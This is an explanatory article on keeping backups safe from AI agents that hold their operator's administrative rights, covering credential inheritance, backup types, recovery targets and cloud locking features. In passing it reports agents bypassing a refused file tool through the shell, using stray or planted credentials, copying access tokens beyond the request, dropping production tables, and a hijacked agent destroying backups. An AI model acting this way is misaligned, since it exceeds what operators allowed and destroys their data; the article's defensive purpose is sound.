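# Backup, isolation and rollback for AI agents that hold their operator's administrative rights

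## What operator-level access, backup and rollback mean

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, the harness, that lets the model run commands and call tools. System administrators use agents to write software, clean up servers and change databases. The operator is the person or team responsible for the work. An agent with operator-level access holds the same administrative rights as its operator, so it can delete anything the operator can.

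Suppose the operator of an online shop asks an agent to clear out a test environment, and the agent, using the operator's credentials, sends a delete command to the production database instead. The credentials and the command are both valid, so the command takes effect. The operator may have a second copy of the orders on another server, a nightly backup, a log of recent changes, or a saved state of the agent's working folder. Some of these will still hold the orders, others will match the emptied database, and a few may have been deleted along with it. The shop's loss depends on which copies survive, how old they are and how long it takes to restore one.

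### How an agent comes to hold the operator's rights

The simplest way for an agent to get operator-level access is to inherit it. A coding agent started from a terminal runs as the user who started it, and so do the commands it issues. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, whether it was prompted by the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. The shell, the program that executes typed commands, gives the agent the broadest access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that an unrestricted shell command can use the user's privileges to read secrets, reach the network, install packages and rewrite a project's version history.

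Harnesses add checks, such as a prompt for approval or a sandbox that confines the agent to certain files, but a check on one tool does not necessarily apply to another. When Li and colleagues had a live model try to write a file outside its permitted folder, one widely used agent completed the write through its shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the agent could get around the file tool's refusal. In another test, helper agents had the same access as the main agent that started them in all 45 runs.

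An agent can also get its operator's rights from credentials that happen to be within its reach. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Software commonly keeps tokens in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Many agents also load skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skills running on the user's own machine can read such variables and files, including those with cloud credentials, without separate permission for each credential. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for rights that every program has simply because it runs in a particular environment.

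Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested this with a small agent whose environment contained secrets. Before he added any protection, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. He had built the setup to demonstrate the risk, so the result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work. He also describes an indirect path, in which a sandboxed agent with few rights of its own can still trigger an automated pipeline that tests and releases software. That pipeline may hold production credentials, and if the agent can write its script, the agent can make the pipeline do what the sandbox forbids.

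Finally, an operator may give the agent an administrator role. Database vendors' introductory guides tend to produce this setup. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, followed the guides for a range of database engines and mostly ended up with a superuser, an identity exempt from the usual permission checks. Some engines had no login at all. This finding covers only the setup the guides describe, so it doesn't show how many operators tighten the settings before they connect an agent.

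An identity here is the user, role or token under which a command reaches a system, and it determines what the command is permitted to do. One agent can hold several identities and do anything that any of them permits. For example, it might have a restricted database user from its instructions, the operator's login from the shell and a cloud token from a forgotten file.

### Commands to the data and commands to the infrastructure

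The kinds of things the agent can destroy also depend on which of those identities it uses. *Control planes and data planes*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, distinguishes two kinds of operation. The control plane comprises the administrative commands that create, change, list and delete resources, such as launching a virtual server or creating a storage container. The data plane does the work those resources exist to do, such as reading from or writing to a disk, fetching a file or answering a query.

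For the shop's database, a statement such as DELETE FROM orders, which removes rows, or DROP TABLE orders, which removes the whole table, goes to the database engine. The engine checks it against its own list of users. The server keeps running afterwards and its disk remains. Depending on the configuration, a log on that disk may hold enough to reconstruct the rows. A command to delete the database server goes to the cloud platform, which checks it against a different list of permissions. This command can remove the engine, the disk, the log and any copies on that disk at once. Kaya and colleagues make the same distinction, treating deployment tools and disk-management interfaces as one layer and statements inside the database as the layer beneath.

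Database permissions and cloud permissions are separate, so limiting one does not limit the other. If an operator gives the agent a read-only database user but leaves a cloud administrator's token in the same shell, the agent cannot run DROP TABLE or delete an order as that user, but it can still use the token to delete the server that holds the database.

### Copies, and ways back to an earlier state

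A backup is a copy kept to restore data after a loss. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, distinguishes backups, which an application can load again, from archives, which serve auditors and legal requirements. A week's wait to retrieve an archive may be acceptable.

A snapshot is a copy of a disk, database or file tree as it stood at one moment. The entry *snapshot* in SNIA's storage industry dictionary uses the plain term only for full copies and lists "delta snapshot" separately. Many products, however, keep only the blocks that have changed and call that a snapshot, which may be useless once the original disk is gone.

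A replica is a copy that stays in sync with the original. Applications can use it "without an intermediate restore process", according to the SNIA dictionary. The main server streams its changes to the replica, which can take over quickly if the main server's hardware fails.

Point-in-time restore needs a full copy of the database, an unbroken log of every change since, and a fairly exact idea of when the damage happened. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the log for one common database, which records every change to the data files and which the engine can replay. *Continuous archiving and point-in-time recovery (PITR)*, a guide from the database vendor Arenadata, explains that replay can stop at any moment after the full copy and leave the database in a consistent state. Suppose the full copy dates from Sunday at midnight and the agent's deletion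 of the orders took effect on Wednesday at 14:07:31. The operator loads Sunday's copy and replays the log only up to 14:07:30 on Wednesday, because replaying one more second would delete the orders again.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. *Snapshot terminology*, from the storage vendor NetApp, uses the word for returning a disk volume to a previous point in time. A checkpoint is a recorded state of an agent or its working environment to which rollback can return. Both words have different meanings in databases, where ROLLBACK cancels a group of changes that are not yet final and a checkpoint is a position in the log from which recovery after a crash begins. An agent checkpoint's recovery boundary is the set of state it covers. According to Li and colleagues, the checkpoints documented for coding agents rewind code and conversation. A database on another server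 lies outside that boundary, so rewinding the conversation in which the agent deleted it will not restore it.

Each of these addresses a different kind of fault. Google counts 24 kinds by combining six causes (user action, operator error, application bugs, infrastructure defects, faulty hardware and site catastrophes) with two scopes, wide or narrow, and two rates, sudden or gradual. The shop's deletion is wide and sudden. But an agent could also write a nightly clean-up job that removes a few valid orders each time, and it might go unnoticed for a month. The table applies only if the copy has survived, which depends on who has permission to delete it.

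| Copy or method | The main disk fails | Someone deletes the data by mistake | Slow damage comes to light weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Covers it, if on other hardware | Usually no help: the deletion arrives too | No help |
| Snapshot | Covers it only if a full copy exists off that disk | Returns to the last snapshot | Helps if an old enough snapshot remains |
| Backup | Covers it, if kept elsewhere | Returns to the last backup | Helps if an old enough backup remains |
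| Point-in-time restore | Covers it, if copy and log are elsewhere | Returns to just before the deletion | Helps as far back as the copy and log reach |
| Agent checkpoint | Covers it only if kept elsewhere | Restores only what lies inside its boundary | Rarely kept for that purpose |

A replica doesn't protect data from a mistaken delete, which surprises people because a live second copy looks like the best protection. Google treats "we have replication" as a classic but flawed answer to the question of whether a backup exists. Replication takes on the order of seconds, so the delete reaches every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. That speed is useful when hardware fails, because the replica is up to date. Backups can undo a recent deletion but go stale, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Data Integrity*.

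A replica can survive a deletion in two cases. If the operator has set it to lag an hour behind the main server, there is an hour to stop replication before the deletion arrives. The replica may also survive if a control-plane command removes the main server, because that is not a change to the data that the replica would copy. Neither case helps much against an agent that goes on to delete the replica as well.

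### How much work and how much time

Staleness and delay have standard measures. In its 2010 guide to contingency planning, the US standards institute, NIST, defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest time a system resource can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. The guide defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point before the disruption to which data can be recovered, given the latest backup. The institute's glossary entry, NIST's *RPO*, uses "must be recovered" instead. A plan is sound only if the recovery point that the backups allow, as in the guide, matches the one that the organisation requires, as in the glossary. In practice, people state the RPO as a length of time, which is how much recent work an organisation accepts losing.

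Suppose the shop makes a backup every midnight and has an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of 4 hours. The agent deletes the database 20 hours after the last backup, and a restore takes 3 hours.

- Lost work: 20 − 0 = 20 hours of orders, within the RPO.
- Time without the system: 3 hours, if the restore starts at once, so the shop is back at hour 23 and within the RTO.

A deletion one minute before the next backup would have lost the shop almost 24 hours of orders, so a daily backup cannot support an RPO of, say, 12 hours. The RTO is measured from the start of the outage, so if the operator takes two hours to understand what has happened, the shop returns at hour 25, five hours after the deletion, and misses its target even though the restore ran as planned.

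More frequent copies reduce the amount of lost work, but some kinds of copy take longer to make than others. In Google's illustration, a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, a database export takes 40 minutes, and a full file system backup takes hours. Restoring probably takes as long as backing up. A copy further removed from the live database protects against more kinds of fault, but it tends to be older and slower to restore.

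If the agent instead damages some of the orders at hour 20 without deleting them, and nobody notices until hour 30, the backup from hour 24 contains the damage too. Only the backup from hour 0 is clean, and restoring it loses 30 hours of work unless someone merges the later good orders back in by hand. A shop that keeps only its latest backup has no clean copy. Ordinary software can cause the same problem, and in a study of 19 recovery efforts at Google, the hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. How long to keep old backups is therefore a separate decision from how often to make new ones.

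### The 3-2-1 rule and the failure domain

The best-known rule of thumb for arranging copies, called 3-2-1, predates AI agents. As Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012) state it in *Data Backup Options*, a guide written for the US government's computer emergency team, the rule is to keep three copies of any important file (the original and two backups), use two different types of storage media, and keep one copy off-site. They credit the 2009 edition of *The DAM Book*, a handbook for photographers. In an earlier edition, Krogh (2005) already reports a saying among computer people that a backup isn't a backup until there are two copies, one of them elsewhere.

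Each number in the rule is meant to protect against a hazard. A backup on the same internal disk as the original is just as vulnerable to damage, so the rule requires further copies on a different medium. Fire or theft can take every medium in the building, so one copy is kept off-site. Ruggiero and Heckathorn also warn that backups which automatically overwrite themselves with the latest version can silently pass on corruption. Keeping three copies does not prevent this if all three update themselves overnight.

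The numbers are meant to spread the copies over more than one failure domain, meaning everything that a single event can destroy together. The domain varies with the event, so for a fire it is the building and for a failed disk it is the disk. *When the Assistant Deleted the Safety Net*, an article by the business continuity consultant Raja K. Iyer in the *Disaster Recovery Journal*, argues that the domain depends on the threat and not just on location, and that with administrative rights, ransomware, a developer or an AI agent can destroy whatever it can reach.

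Keeping backups far apart does little to protect them from an agent with operator-level access. The shop could satisfy the 3-2-1 rule by keeping its orders on a server in Frankfurt, one backup on a different kind of storage in the same city and another backup in Singapore. The Singapore copy would survive a fire in Frankfurt, but if one administrator login can delete all three copies, an agent using that login can remove them in a few commands.

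## Why the agent's permissions decide whether a backup survives

A backup survives an agent only if no chain of actions open to the agent's identities can delete it, overwrite it, shorten its retention period, or destroy its decryption key. The chain may be a single command or span several roles and services. The operator's instructions do not change this, because an agent that misreads an instruction still has the same rights. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states that "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where the blast radius is everything that one mistake or intrusion can affect before someone has to authorise a further step.

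An agent can destroy a backup without sending a delete command. If it empties the orders table, a nightly backup job that keeps only the newest copy will overwrite the last good one. If it cuts the retention period from thirty days to one, the platform automatically removes the older copies. And if it destroys the encryption key, the backup stays in place but nobody can read it. Before coding agents existed, Baker, Shah and colleagues warned in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that when all copies in a digital archive use one key, losing that key makes them all useless.

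### Indirect paths

An operator can check whether a backup would survive by first listing every identity the agent can use now. The operator then adds any role those identities can take on, any credential they can create or read, and any service that will act for them using its own rights. New entries may give access to others, so the operator repeats this step until the list stops growing. An identity that can edit permissions counts as holding every right it could grant itself. The backup survives if nothing on the finished list can delete it, overwrite it, shorten its retention or destroy its key.

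An agent whose own permissions look harmless may therefore still be able to get a backup deleted. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that has no right to delete a snapshot but might still be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit an identity policy, retrieve a stored administrator's token, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete the snapshot.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies the smallest groups of participants that can bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. A participant may be the agent, the user who approves its requests, or a second language model that reviews them. The paper tests 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents. One of these agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing. In that mode, the agent could still bring about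 the same 537 outcomes by itself as in normal mode, because it kept its shell and could delegate work to other agents. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, which reduced the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a control changes what an agent can do only if it closes every route to an outcome or makes another participant necessary on the routes that remain. Adding agents doesn't by itself protect a backup, because a helper agent with the same rights can also delete it alone. A reviewer does help if the platform blocks deletion without the reviewer's consent. Like any audit of backup permissions, their method underestimates what the system can do if the investigators miss a route, so a clean result is reliable only if the search was thorough.

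In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) distinguish an agent's mandate, what the operator authorised it to accomplish, from its effective authority, what its tools, credentials, network reach and enforced controls together allow it to cause. If a control reliably blocks an effect, that effect is outside the agent's effective authority. But they concede that this authority is hard to list in full when an agent discovers credentials, delegates work or changes its environment as it runs.

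### Six copies of the shop's orders

Suppose the shop's agent has an administrator role in the production account, and the operator keeps six copies of the orders. The table compares an accident, in which the agent deletes the live data and stops, with the worst case, in which it goes on to destroy everything its rights allow it to.

| Copy | The agent deletes only the live data | The agent destroys all it can |
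|---|---|---|
| Replica | Usually lost, because the deletion arrives too | Lost |
| Automatic snapshot | Depends on whether the platform removes it along with the database | Lost |
| Manual snapshot | Survives | Lost |
| Locked copy in the same account | Survives | Survives until the lock expires, if the agent can neither lift the lock nor destroy the key |
| Copy in a second account whose role the agent can take on | Survives | Lost |
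| Copy in an account the agent cannot reach | Survives | Survives |

The administrator role covers the replica and both snapshots, so the agent can delete them with a few more commands. The manual snapshot is more likely than the automatic one to survive an accident because the platform doesn't treat it as part of the database, but this offers no protection if the agent sends a command to delete the snapshot itself.

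The locked copy can survive an agent that holds the administrator role in the same account, but only if the platform refuses deletion to everyone, administrators included, until a set date. Some products let a sufficiently privileged user lift the lock, so an agent with that privilege can lift it and then delete the copy. The key and the account need the same protection as the copy. If someone closes an AWS member account, the closure becomes permanent after 90 days and AWS deletes all the content.

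Storing backups in a second account may add no protection. According to AWS documentation, when a company opens a new account through the AWS Organizations console, AWS automatically creates a role in it with full administrative permissions and makes that role available to the company's management account. An agent with administrator rights in the management account can therefore take on the role and delete backups in an account that looks separate. Existing accounts that join by invitation do not get the role automatically, and an agent confined to another member account gets no access through it.

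A backup in an account the agent can't reach survives only if the transfer of new backups doesn't give the agent access. If production sends its backups there using an identity that can also overwrite old ones, an agent that controls production can use that identity to overwrite them. It is safer for the backup account to fetch the data itself and keep earlier versions, so that a backup of an emptied database doesn't replace the last good copy.

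The account that holds a backup therefore doesn't determine whether the agent can destroy it. The agent has no authority to destroy the locked copy in its own account, but it can destroy the copy in the second account. A backup is independent if no identity the agent can use, directly or indirectly, can delete it, alter it or make it unreadable, and an operator can't tell this from the account's name. Iyer's *Disaster Recovery Journal* article recommends a separate account for cloud backups, but it also requires separate roles and credentials, and the AWS example shows why the roles and credentials matter more.

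### What a shared authority does to the odds

Operators often respond to the risk of loss by adding copies, which works well only if the copies fail independently. When one event can destroy them all, reliability engineers call the result a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Engineers usually estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model splits each component's failures into an independent part and a shared part.

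Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, that the shop has three copies, each with a probability p = 0.01 of being lost in a given year, and that a share b = 0.1 of those losses comes from events that destroy all three copies at once.

- If every loss were independent: P(all lost) = p³ = 0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million.
- With the shared events: P(all lost) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)³ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand.

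The shared events make losing every copy about a thousand times more likely, so they account for nearly all of the remaining risk. A fourth copy under the same authority would reduce that risk by less than a tenth of one percent, while halving b would cut it roughly in half. With these numbers, the shared events would still contribute as much risk as the independent ones if only about one loss in 10,000 were shared.

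Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist from an industrial safety standard that gives values of b between 1% and 10% for sensors, so b = 0.1 is at the top of that range. But values for sensors are weak evidence about agents. The model also assumes that a shared event always destroys every copy. This fits a single administrator login that reaches all three copies, but it exaggerates the danger from an event that reaches only two.

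Baker and colleagues found a similar effect with a different model. For two mirrored disks that are checked for hidden damage three times a year, they estimated a 0.8% chance of losing the data within 50 years if faults were independent. The chance rose to 7.8% when they assumed that one fault makes the next arrive ten times sooner on average. They concluded that extra copies add little reliability unless their faults are independent. They named administration as one source of dependence, because a single human error can damage every copy under unified control.

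### The case for keeping a backup in the same account

Even so, a same-account backup is often the right one to restore from. Most faults that operators plan for are not directed at the backup. A disk fails, a migration (a change to a database's structure) goes wrong halfway through, or someone runs a DELETE statement without the condition that should have limited it. A recent snapshot in the same account can repair all of these, provided the disk fault hasn't destroyed the snapshot too. The operator already has the credentials, doesn't need to move data between accounts, and can start the restore without waiting for another team. This may determine whether a business that has promised to restore service within four hours meets its target.

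Accessible copies are also easier to maintain. Comparing disks with tape, Baker and colleagues point out that software can check and repair an online copy quickly and without human handling. Someone has to fetch, mount and return an offline copy, and each step can introduce errors. A malicious insider can also damage offline copies, and because these are harder to check, the damage may go unnoticed for longer. The comparison applies only partly to cloud accounts, since a second account can also be online, but a rarely inspected backup is a problem in either setting.

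Ordinary backups also have experimental support. When Kaya and colleagues applied scripted mistakes to four relational database engines, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected rows. The scripts made their mistakes in the database and left the backups alone, and the case for same-account backups depends on that condition.

An agent can also destroy backups by accident. Backups are large, old and rarely read, so they are obvious candidates for deletion when an agent is told to free up space. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives a plausible hypothetical example. A database agent finds a backup disk 95% full and a folder on it named "active". It assumes the folder holds backups still in progress, but the folder holds the only restore points for production. The agent deletes the contents, which its permissions allow. The live database is unharmed, so the operator may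 not discover the loss until it needs to restore something. In Kaya and colleagues' tests with live agents, 392 trials in the default setup had losses, and in 215 of those the only loss was a backup copy stored beside the original table.

It therefore makes sense to keep a same-account backup for speed and an independent one in case the first is lost. The independent backup can be somewhat older and slower to restore, as long as the operator has decided the resulting loss of work is acceptable.

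### Accidents and compromised agents

The independent backup needs more isolation if the operator is guarding against deliberate destruction as well as accidents. An agent that makes a mistake destroys what its task touches. It has no reason to search for other copies, and it usually stops when the task appears complete. A manual snapshot that the task doesn't touch may survive, and so may a deleted resource that the platform keeps for a week before erasing it.

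An attacker who controls the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, has a reason to look for the backups first. The attacker can use roles that no ordinary task would require, or shorten retention periods and wait for the backups to expire. The probabilities calculated above no longer apply, because they assume that each copy is lost separately and by accident. An attacker can deliberately destroy any copy that the agent has the authority to destroy, however unlikely its accidental loss was. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which ordinary and protected backups both repaired simple corruption, but only the protected storage survived an attack that also destroyed the agent's ordinary backups.

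A safeguard against a compromised agent has to work whatever the agent tries, so it also covers accidents. An operator who worries only about accidents might accept a backup that the agent could delete but has no ordinary reason to touch, which relies on the agent behaving as expected.

### Whether the agent should have these rights at all

An operator could make the agent less powerful instead of protecting backups from a powerful agent. Under the principle of least privilege, an identity should have only the rights its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Jarmak recommends that agents have read-only access by default. If an agent needs to change something, it gets a separate, short-lived right to perform one named operation on one target. For example, an agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and configuration, then propose returning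 to the previous version. A person or a separate policy system would authorise that single step. This procedure would never grant rights over backups, but the agent could still see when the last backup ran and whether the latest restore test succeeded.

Jarmak also proposes testing both what these limits block and what they allow. The system that enforces the permission must refuse the forbidden change when the agent attempts it under its ordinary identity. The intended operation must succeed under the temporary identity, while related destructive operations still fail. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to a role or tool, since a pass applies only to the configuration tested.

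Salomon and colleagues describe a case that shows why a good outcome is weak evidence that the permissions were safe. Three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts for their coding agents, whose environments contained credentials for production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE commands against production. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. The authors work for a company that develops security technology for coding agents, and they can't release the underlying records, so the case is best read as an illustration.

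Approval settings can greatly change what an agent can do alone. In OpenAI's Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the agent could bring about roughly 53% of the outcomes by itself in the two modes with a reviewer, and 100% in the mode called Full Access. The agent and its reviewer could already bring about almost all of them together, so Full Access mainly removed the need for the reviewer. A reviewer is a safeguard only when paying attention, but Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full participant regardless of diligence, and they note that people accept most permission prompts.

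The main objection to least privilege is that useful work often needs broad rights. An agent that migrates a database has to change its structure, and one that cleans up servers has to delete things. Jarmak reports a practitioner's account in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. Separating read access from write access helps with the first problem but exposes more data to the agent. Some platforms, though, offer only coarse permissions that don't separate harmless requests from destructive ones. The evidence for applying least privilege to agents is also thin. Jarmak's direct support consists of two practitioners' accounts, and there is no controlled comparison. One of the accounts describes an agent that deleted a production database whose backups were open to the same credentials.

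Agents also sometimes find credentials that give them rights their operators never meant to grant. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. It reports that the survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and that 2,117 of those still worked. These are public leaks, so they show how carelessly people store credentials but not how many an agent would find on a given machine.

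*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested what agents do when they find a credential. A language model continued 100 real coding sessions, playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. The agent's own credential failed while it was trying to submit code, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. Similarly, in Kaya and colleagues' restricted setup, agents used a planted superuser credential in 24 of 4,032 trials.

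These rates are low, but an agent may come across stray credentials many times. If it has a 1% chance of using one on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent does not need to be hostile. Lim and Neo cite an OpenAI report of a model that copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. An operator who relies on least privilege to protect a backup therefore has to ensure that no machine or file the agent can read contains credentials that can delete the backup.

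## What cloud platforms and official guidance say about protecting backups

Cloud providers document who can remove each protection on a backup and how long they must wait. Many protections restrict ordinary users but let administrators bypass them, so an agent with its operator's administrative rights needs only an extra command to do the same. Stricter protections bind administrators too, because some regulators require companies to keep records that nobody can alter. AWS reports that an outside firm, Cohasset Associates, assessed its backup lock for use under the rules of US financial regulators.

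### Safeguards against a mistaken delete

A deletion protection flag makes the platform refuse to delete a resource while the flag is on. In Amazon RDS, the AWS service that runs databases for customers, the flag is on by default for any database created in the web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. An administrator can turn it off without interrupting the database. An agent may stop and ask when the platform refuses, but it can also turn off the flag and repeat the delete. The flag protects only the database server from deletion, so an agent can still delete a table with a command such as `DROP TABLE orders`.

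Whoever sends the delete command can have RDS take a final snapshot first, and can also have it keep the automated backups for the retention period in force at the time. If they choose neither, RDS deletes the automated backups in the same region and the customer can't recover them. Manual snapshots and automated backups already replicated to another region survive, and a read replica in the same region becomes a standalone database. If the shop's agent deleted the server this way, the operator might still have last month's manual snapshot and a replica with nearly all the orders.

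But the agent can delete these remaining backups too. AWS's *Deleting a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* explains how to delete manual snapshots, and notes that setting the retention period to zero removes the automated ones while the database keeps running. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, a single command removes an automated backup kept after its database was deleted. The last resort is AWS's support team, which customers should contact immediately after an accidental deletion. AWS says that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, which is too uncertain to rely on in a recovery plan.

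Delayed deletion gives the operator a more definite period in which to recover a backup. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, calls it soft delete and keeps deleted backups recoverable for 14 to 180 days. The default is 14 days, at no extra charge. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* describes soft delete as enforced by default across Azure's global regions, though in some of them enforcement is still a preview that covers only new vaults. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* warns that an attacker with a backup administrator's credentials can still shorten the recovery period if the operator hasn't made soft delete permanent with the "always-on" setting.

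Other providers use similar delays or automatic copies. The database engines Cassandra and ClickHouse make it possible by default to recover a dropped table, and the hosting company Railway changed its deletion policy after an agent deleted a customer's data. A delay works well against accidental deletion if someone notices the loss in time.

### Locks that bind the administrator

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, can lock a copy until a set date using a feature called Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can override the lock by adding a marker to the delete request. The web console adds this marker by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked copy there without explicitly overriding the lock. In compliance mode, no user can delete the locked copy or shorten its retention, not even the root user, which has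 the most authority in an AWS account. The only way to remove the copy early is to delete the account, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*.

Object Lock applies to individual versions of a file. If an agent sends an ordinary delete request for a locked backup, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, which hides the backup but leaves the locked version in place. S3 rejects a delete request that names the locked version. Overwriting the backup creates a new version and also leaves the locked one in place. An operator who finds a backup missing should therefore look for older versions before concluding that it is lost.

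S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date, but any user with permission to manage legal holds can remove it. An administrator with that permission can lift the hold and then delete the backup, unless a retention lock also covers it.

AWS Backup, a separate service that schedules backups and stores them in vaults, has a feature called Vault Lock with a similar pair of modes. A user with sufficient permissions can remove a governance lock at any time. A compliance lock becomes permanent after a grace period that the operator sets, which must be at least 72 hours. If the shop's operator creates one at noon on Monday with the shortest grace period, an agent with the right permissions can still remove it until noon on Thursday. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups. Someone setting up the lock from the command line can easily miss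 the difference, because AWS creates a compliance lock only if the command includes a grace period, and otherwise creates a governance lock.

Immutability on an Azure vault can be disabled, enabled, or enabled and locked. When it is enabled, Azure blocks operations that would lose backups, but an administrator can turn it off again. Locking it is irreversible, and Microsoft recommends doing so once the operator is satisfied with the effects. Immutability that is enabled but not locked protects against ordinary mistakes but gives little protection against an agent that controls the vault's settings.

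Each Google Cloud backup vault has a minimum retention period of between 1 day and 99 years, and until it has passed, neither the customer nor Google can delete a backup by hand. The operator can also lock the minimum from a chosen date. After that date, according to Google Cloud, not even a Project Owner, the administrator of a Google Cloud project (roughly what AWS calls an account), can lower it. Before that date, an administrator can lower the minimum or remove the lock, but Google Cloud says such changes apply only to backups made later. If an agent lowers the minimum today, last night's backup keeps its original retention period.

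A vault's lock can end before the backup plan's retention period does. Suppose the shop's plan keeps copies for seven days, but the vault's minimum is three. By default, Google Cloud enforces retention only for the first three days, so someone with the right permissions can delete a four-day-old copy. If the operator chooses a different setting when creating the vault, Google Cloud enforces all seven days.

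A fixed lock also protects old copies for less time than new ones. If the shop locks every nightly backup for 30 days, last night's copy has almost 30 days left, but one made 29 days ago has only a day. The older copy may be the only one from before some slow corruption began. S3's variable retention addresses this with an event hold, which keeps the unlocking date a set period away. If that period is 30 days and an agent releases the hold, the copy stays locked for another 30 days, however old it is. AWS suggests using variable retention to guarantee time for recovery after ransomware or accidental deletion. In governance mode, though, an agent with the override permission can still delete the copy.

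The data platform Snowflake offers its own write-once backups. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), by a Snowflake product manager, claims that once such a backup exists, no user, role or agent, including the account administrator, can alter or delete it. It argues that backups in the same account and under the same roles are insufficient as a last resort. The article is marketing for the feature it describes, and it doesn't explain what happens to the backups if someone closes the account.

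### Storage outside the account, and other people's consent

Some vaults keep their contents in an account that belongs to the provider. AWS calls its version a logically air-gapped vault, meaning that it is isolated by permissions rather than by physical disconnection from every network. The customer manages the vault from its own account, but the backups sit in an account that AWS's backup service owns. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, every such vault has a lock in compliance mode and a minimum retention of at least seven days. Google Cloud similarly stores vault data in a project that Google manages, and says that users in the customer's organisation can't see or reach the underlying storage directly.

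This arrangement blocks ways around the backup service, such as deleting the disk beneath it. The agent can still use the service's own commands, so the backup's safety depends on which commands the service refuses. If the agent administers the account that owns the vault, it may also be able to change who can restore from the vault. In a reference design for recovery after an attack, AWS therefore places the vault in a dedicated recovery account, where a compromised identity from production can't change the controls. Restored systems go into a third environment with no network path or trust relationship to production.

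An operator can also require another person's consent for protected operations on a backup vault. Azure does this with multi-user authorization, which relies on a separate resource called a Resource Guard. Before allowing a protected operation, Azure checks that the administrator has permission on both the vault and the guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes the usual sequence, in which the vault's administrator requests access and the guard's owner grants a limited role, then withdraws it after the operation. If the owner grants a broader role, the administrator may be able to delete the guard.

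The guard always covers two operations, disabling soft delete and removing multi-user authorization. The operator can exclude the others, which include stopping backups, shortening retention and turning off immutability. Microsoft rates the isolation as lowest when the vault and guard are in the same subscription (Azure's rough equivalent of an account) and highest when they are in different tenants (separate organisational directories). If the agent can use the identities of both administrators, the second approval adds no protection. The guard doesn't protect the original data, so the agent can still delete the live database without a second approval.

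AWS's multi-party approval instead helps the operator reach backups when the usual account is compromised or inaccessible. The operator sets up an approval team, preferably in a second AWS organisation, and links it to the vault in advance. A recovery account can then request access, and once enough team members agree, AWS creates an access point through which that account can restore the backups. The access point contains no data of its own, so deleting it doesn't harm the backups. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* adds that an administrator of the vault's account can't unlink the team without the team's consent.

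Since May 2026, each approver has also had to enter a six-digit code that AWS sends to their registered e-mail address (AWS, 2026). The code makes it harder for someone who has only an approver's login to cast a vote. It helps less if the agent can read the approver's e-mail, as an assistant with access to its operator's mailbox may well be able to.

### What remains exposed behind a lock

Even if a lock blocks every request to delete a backup, the backup can become unusable if its encryption key is deleted. By default, a logically air-gapped vault uses a key that AWS owns, and the customer can't destroy that key while the vault holds backups. The customer can instead choose its own key when creating the vault, but can't switch keys afterwards. An agent that administers the account holding the customer's key may be able to schedule the key's deletion. AWS's key service deletes a key only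 after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, so an operator who notices in time can cancel the deletion. AWS recommends using its own keys or, for customers that must supply theirs, a key from another account in an organisation dedicated to recovery.

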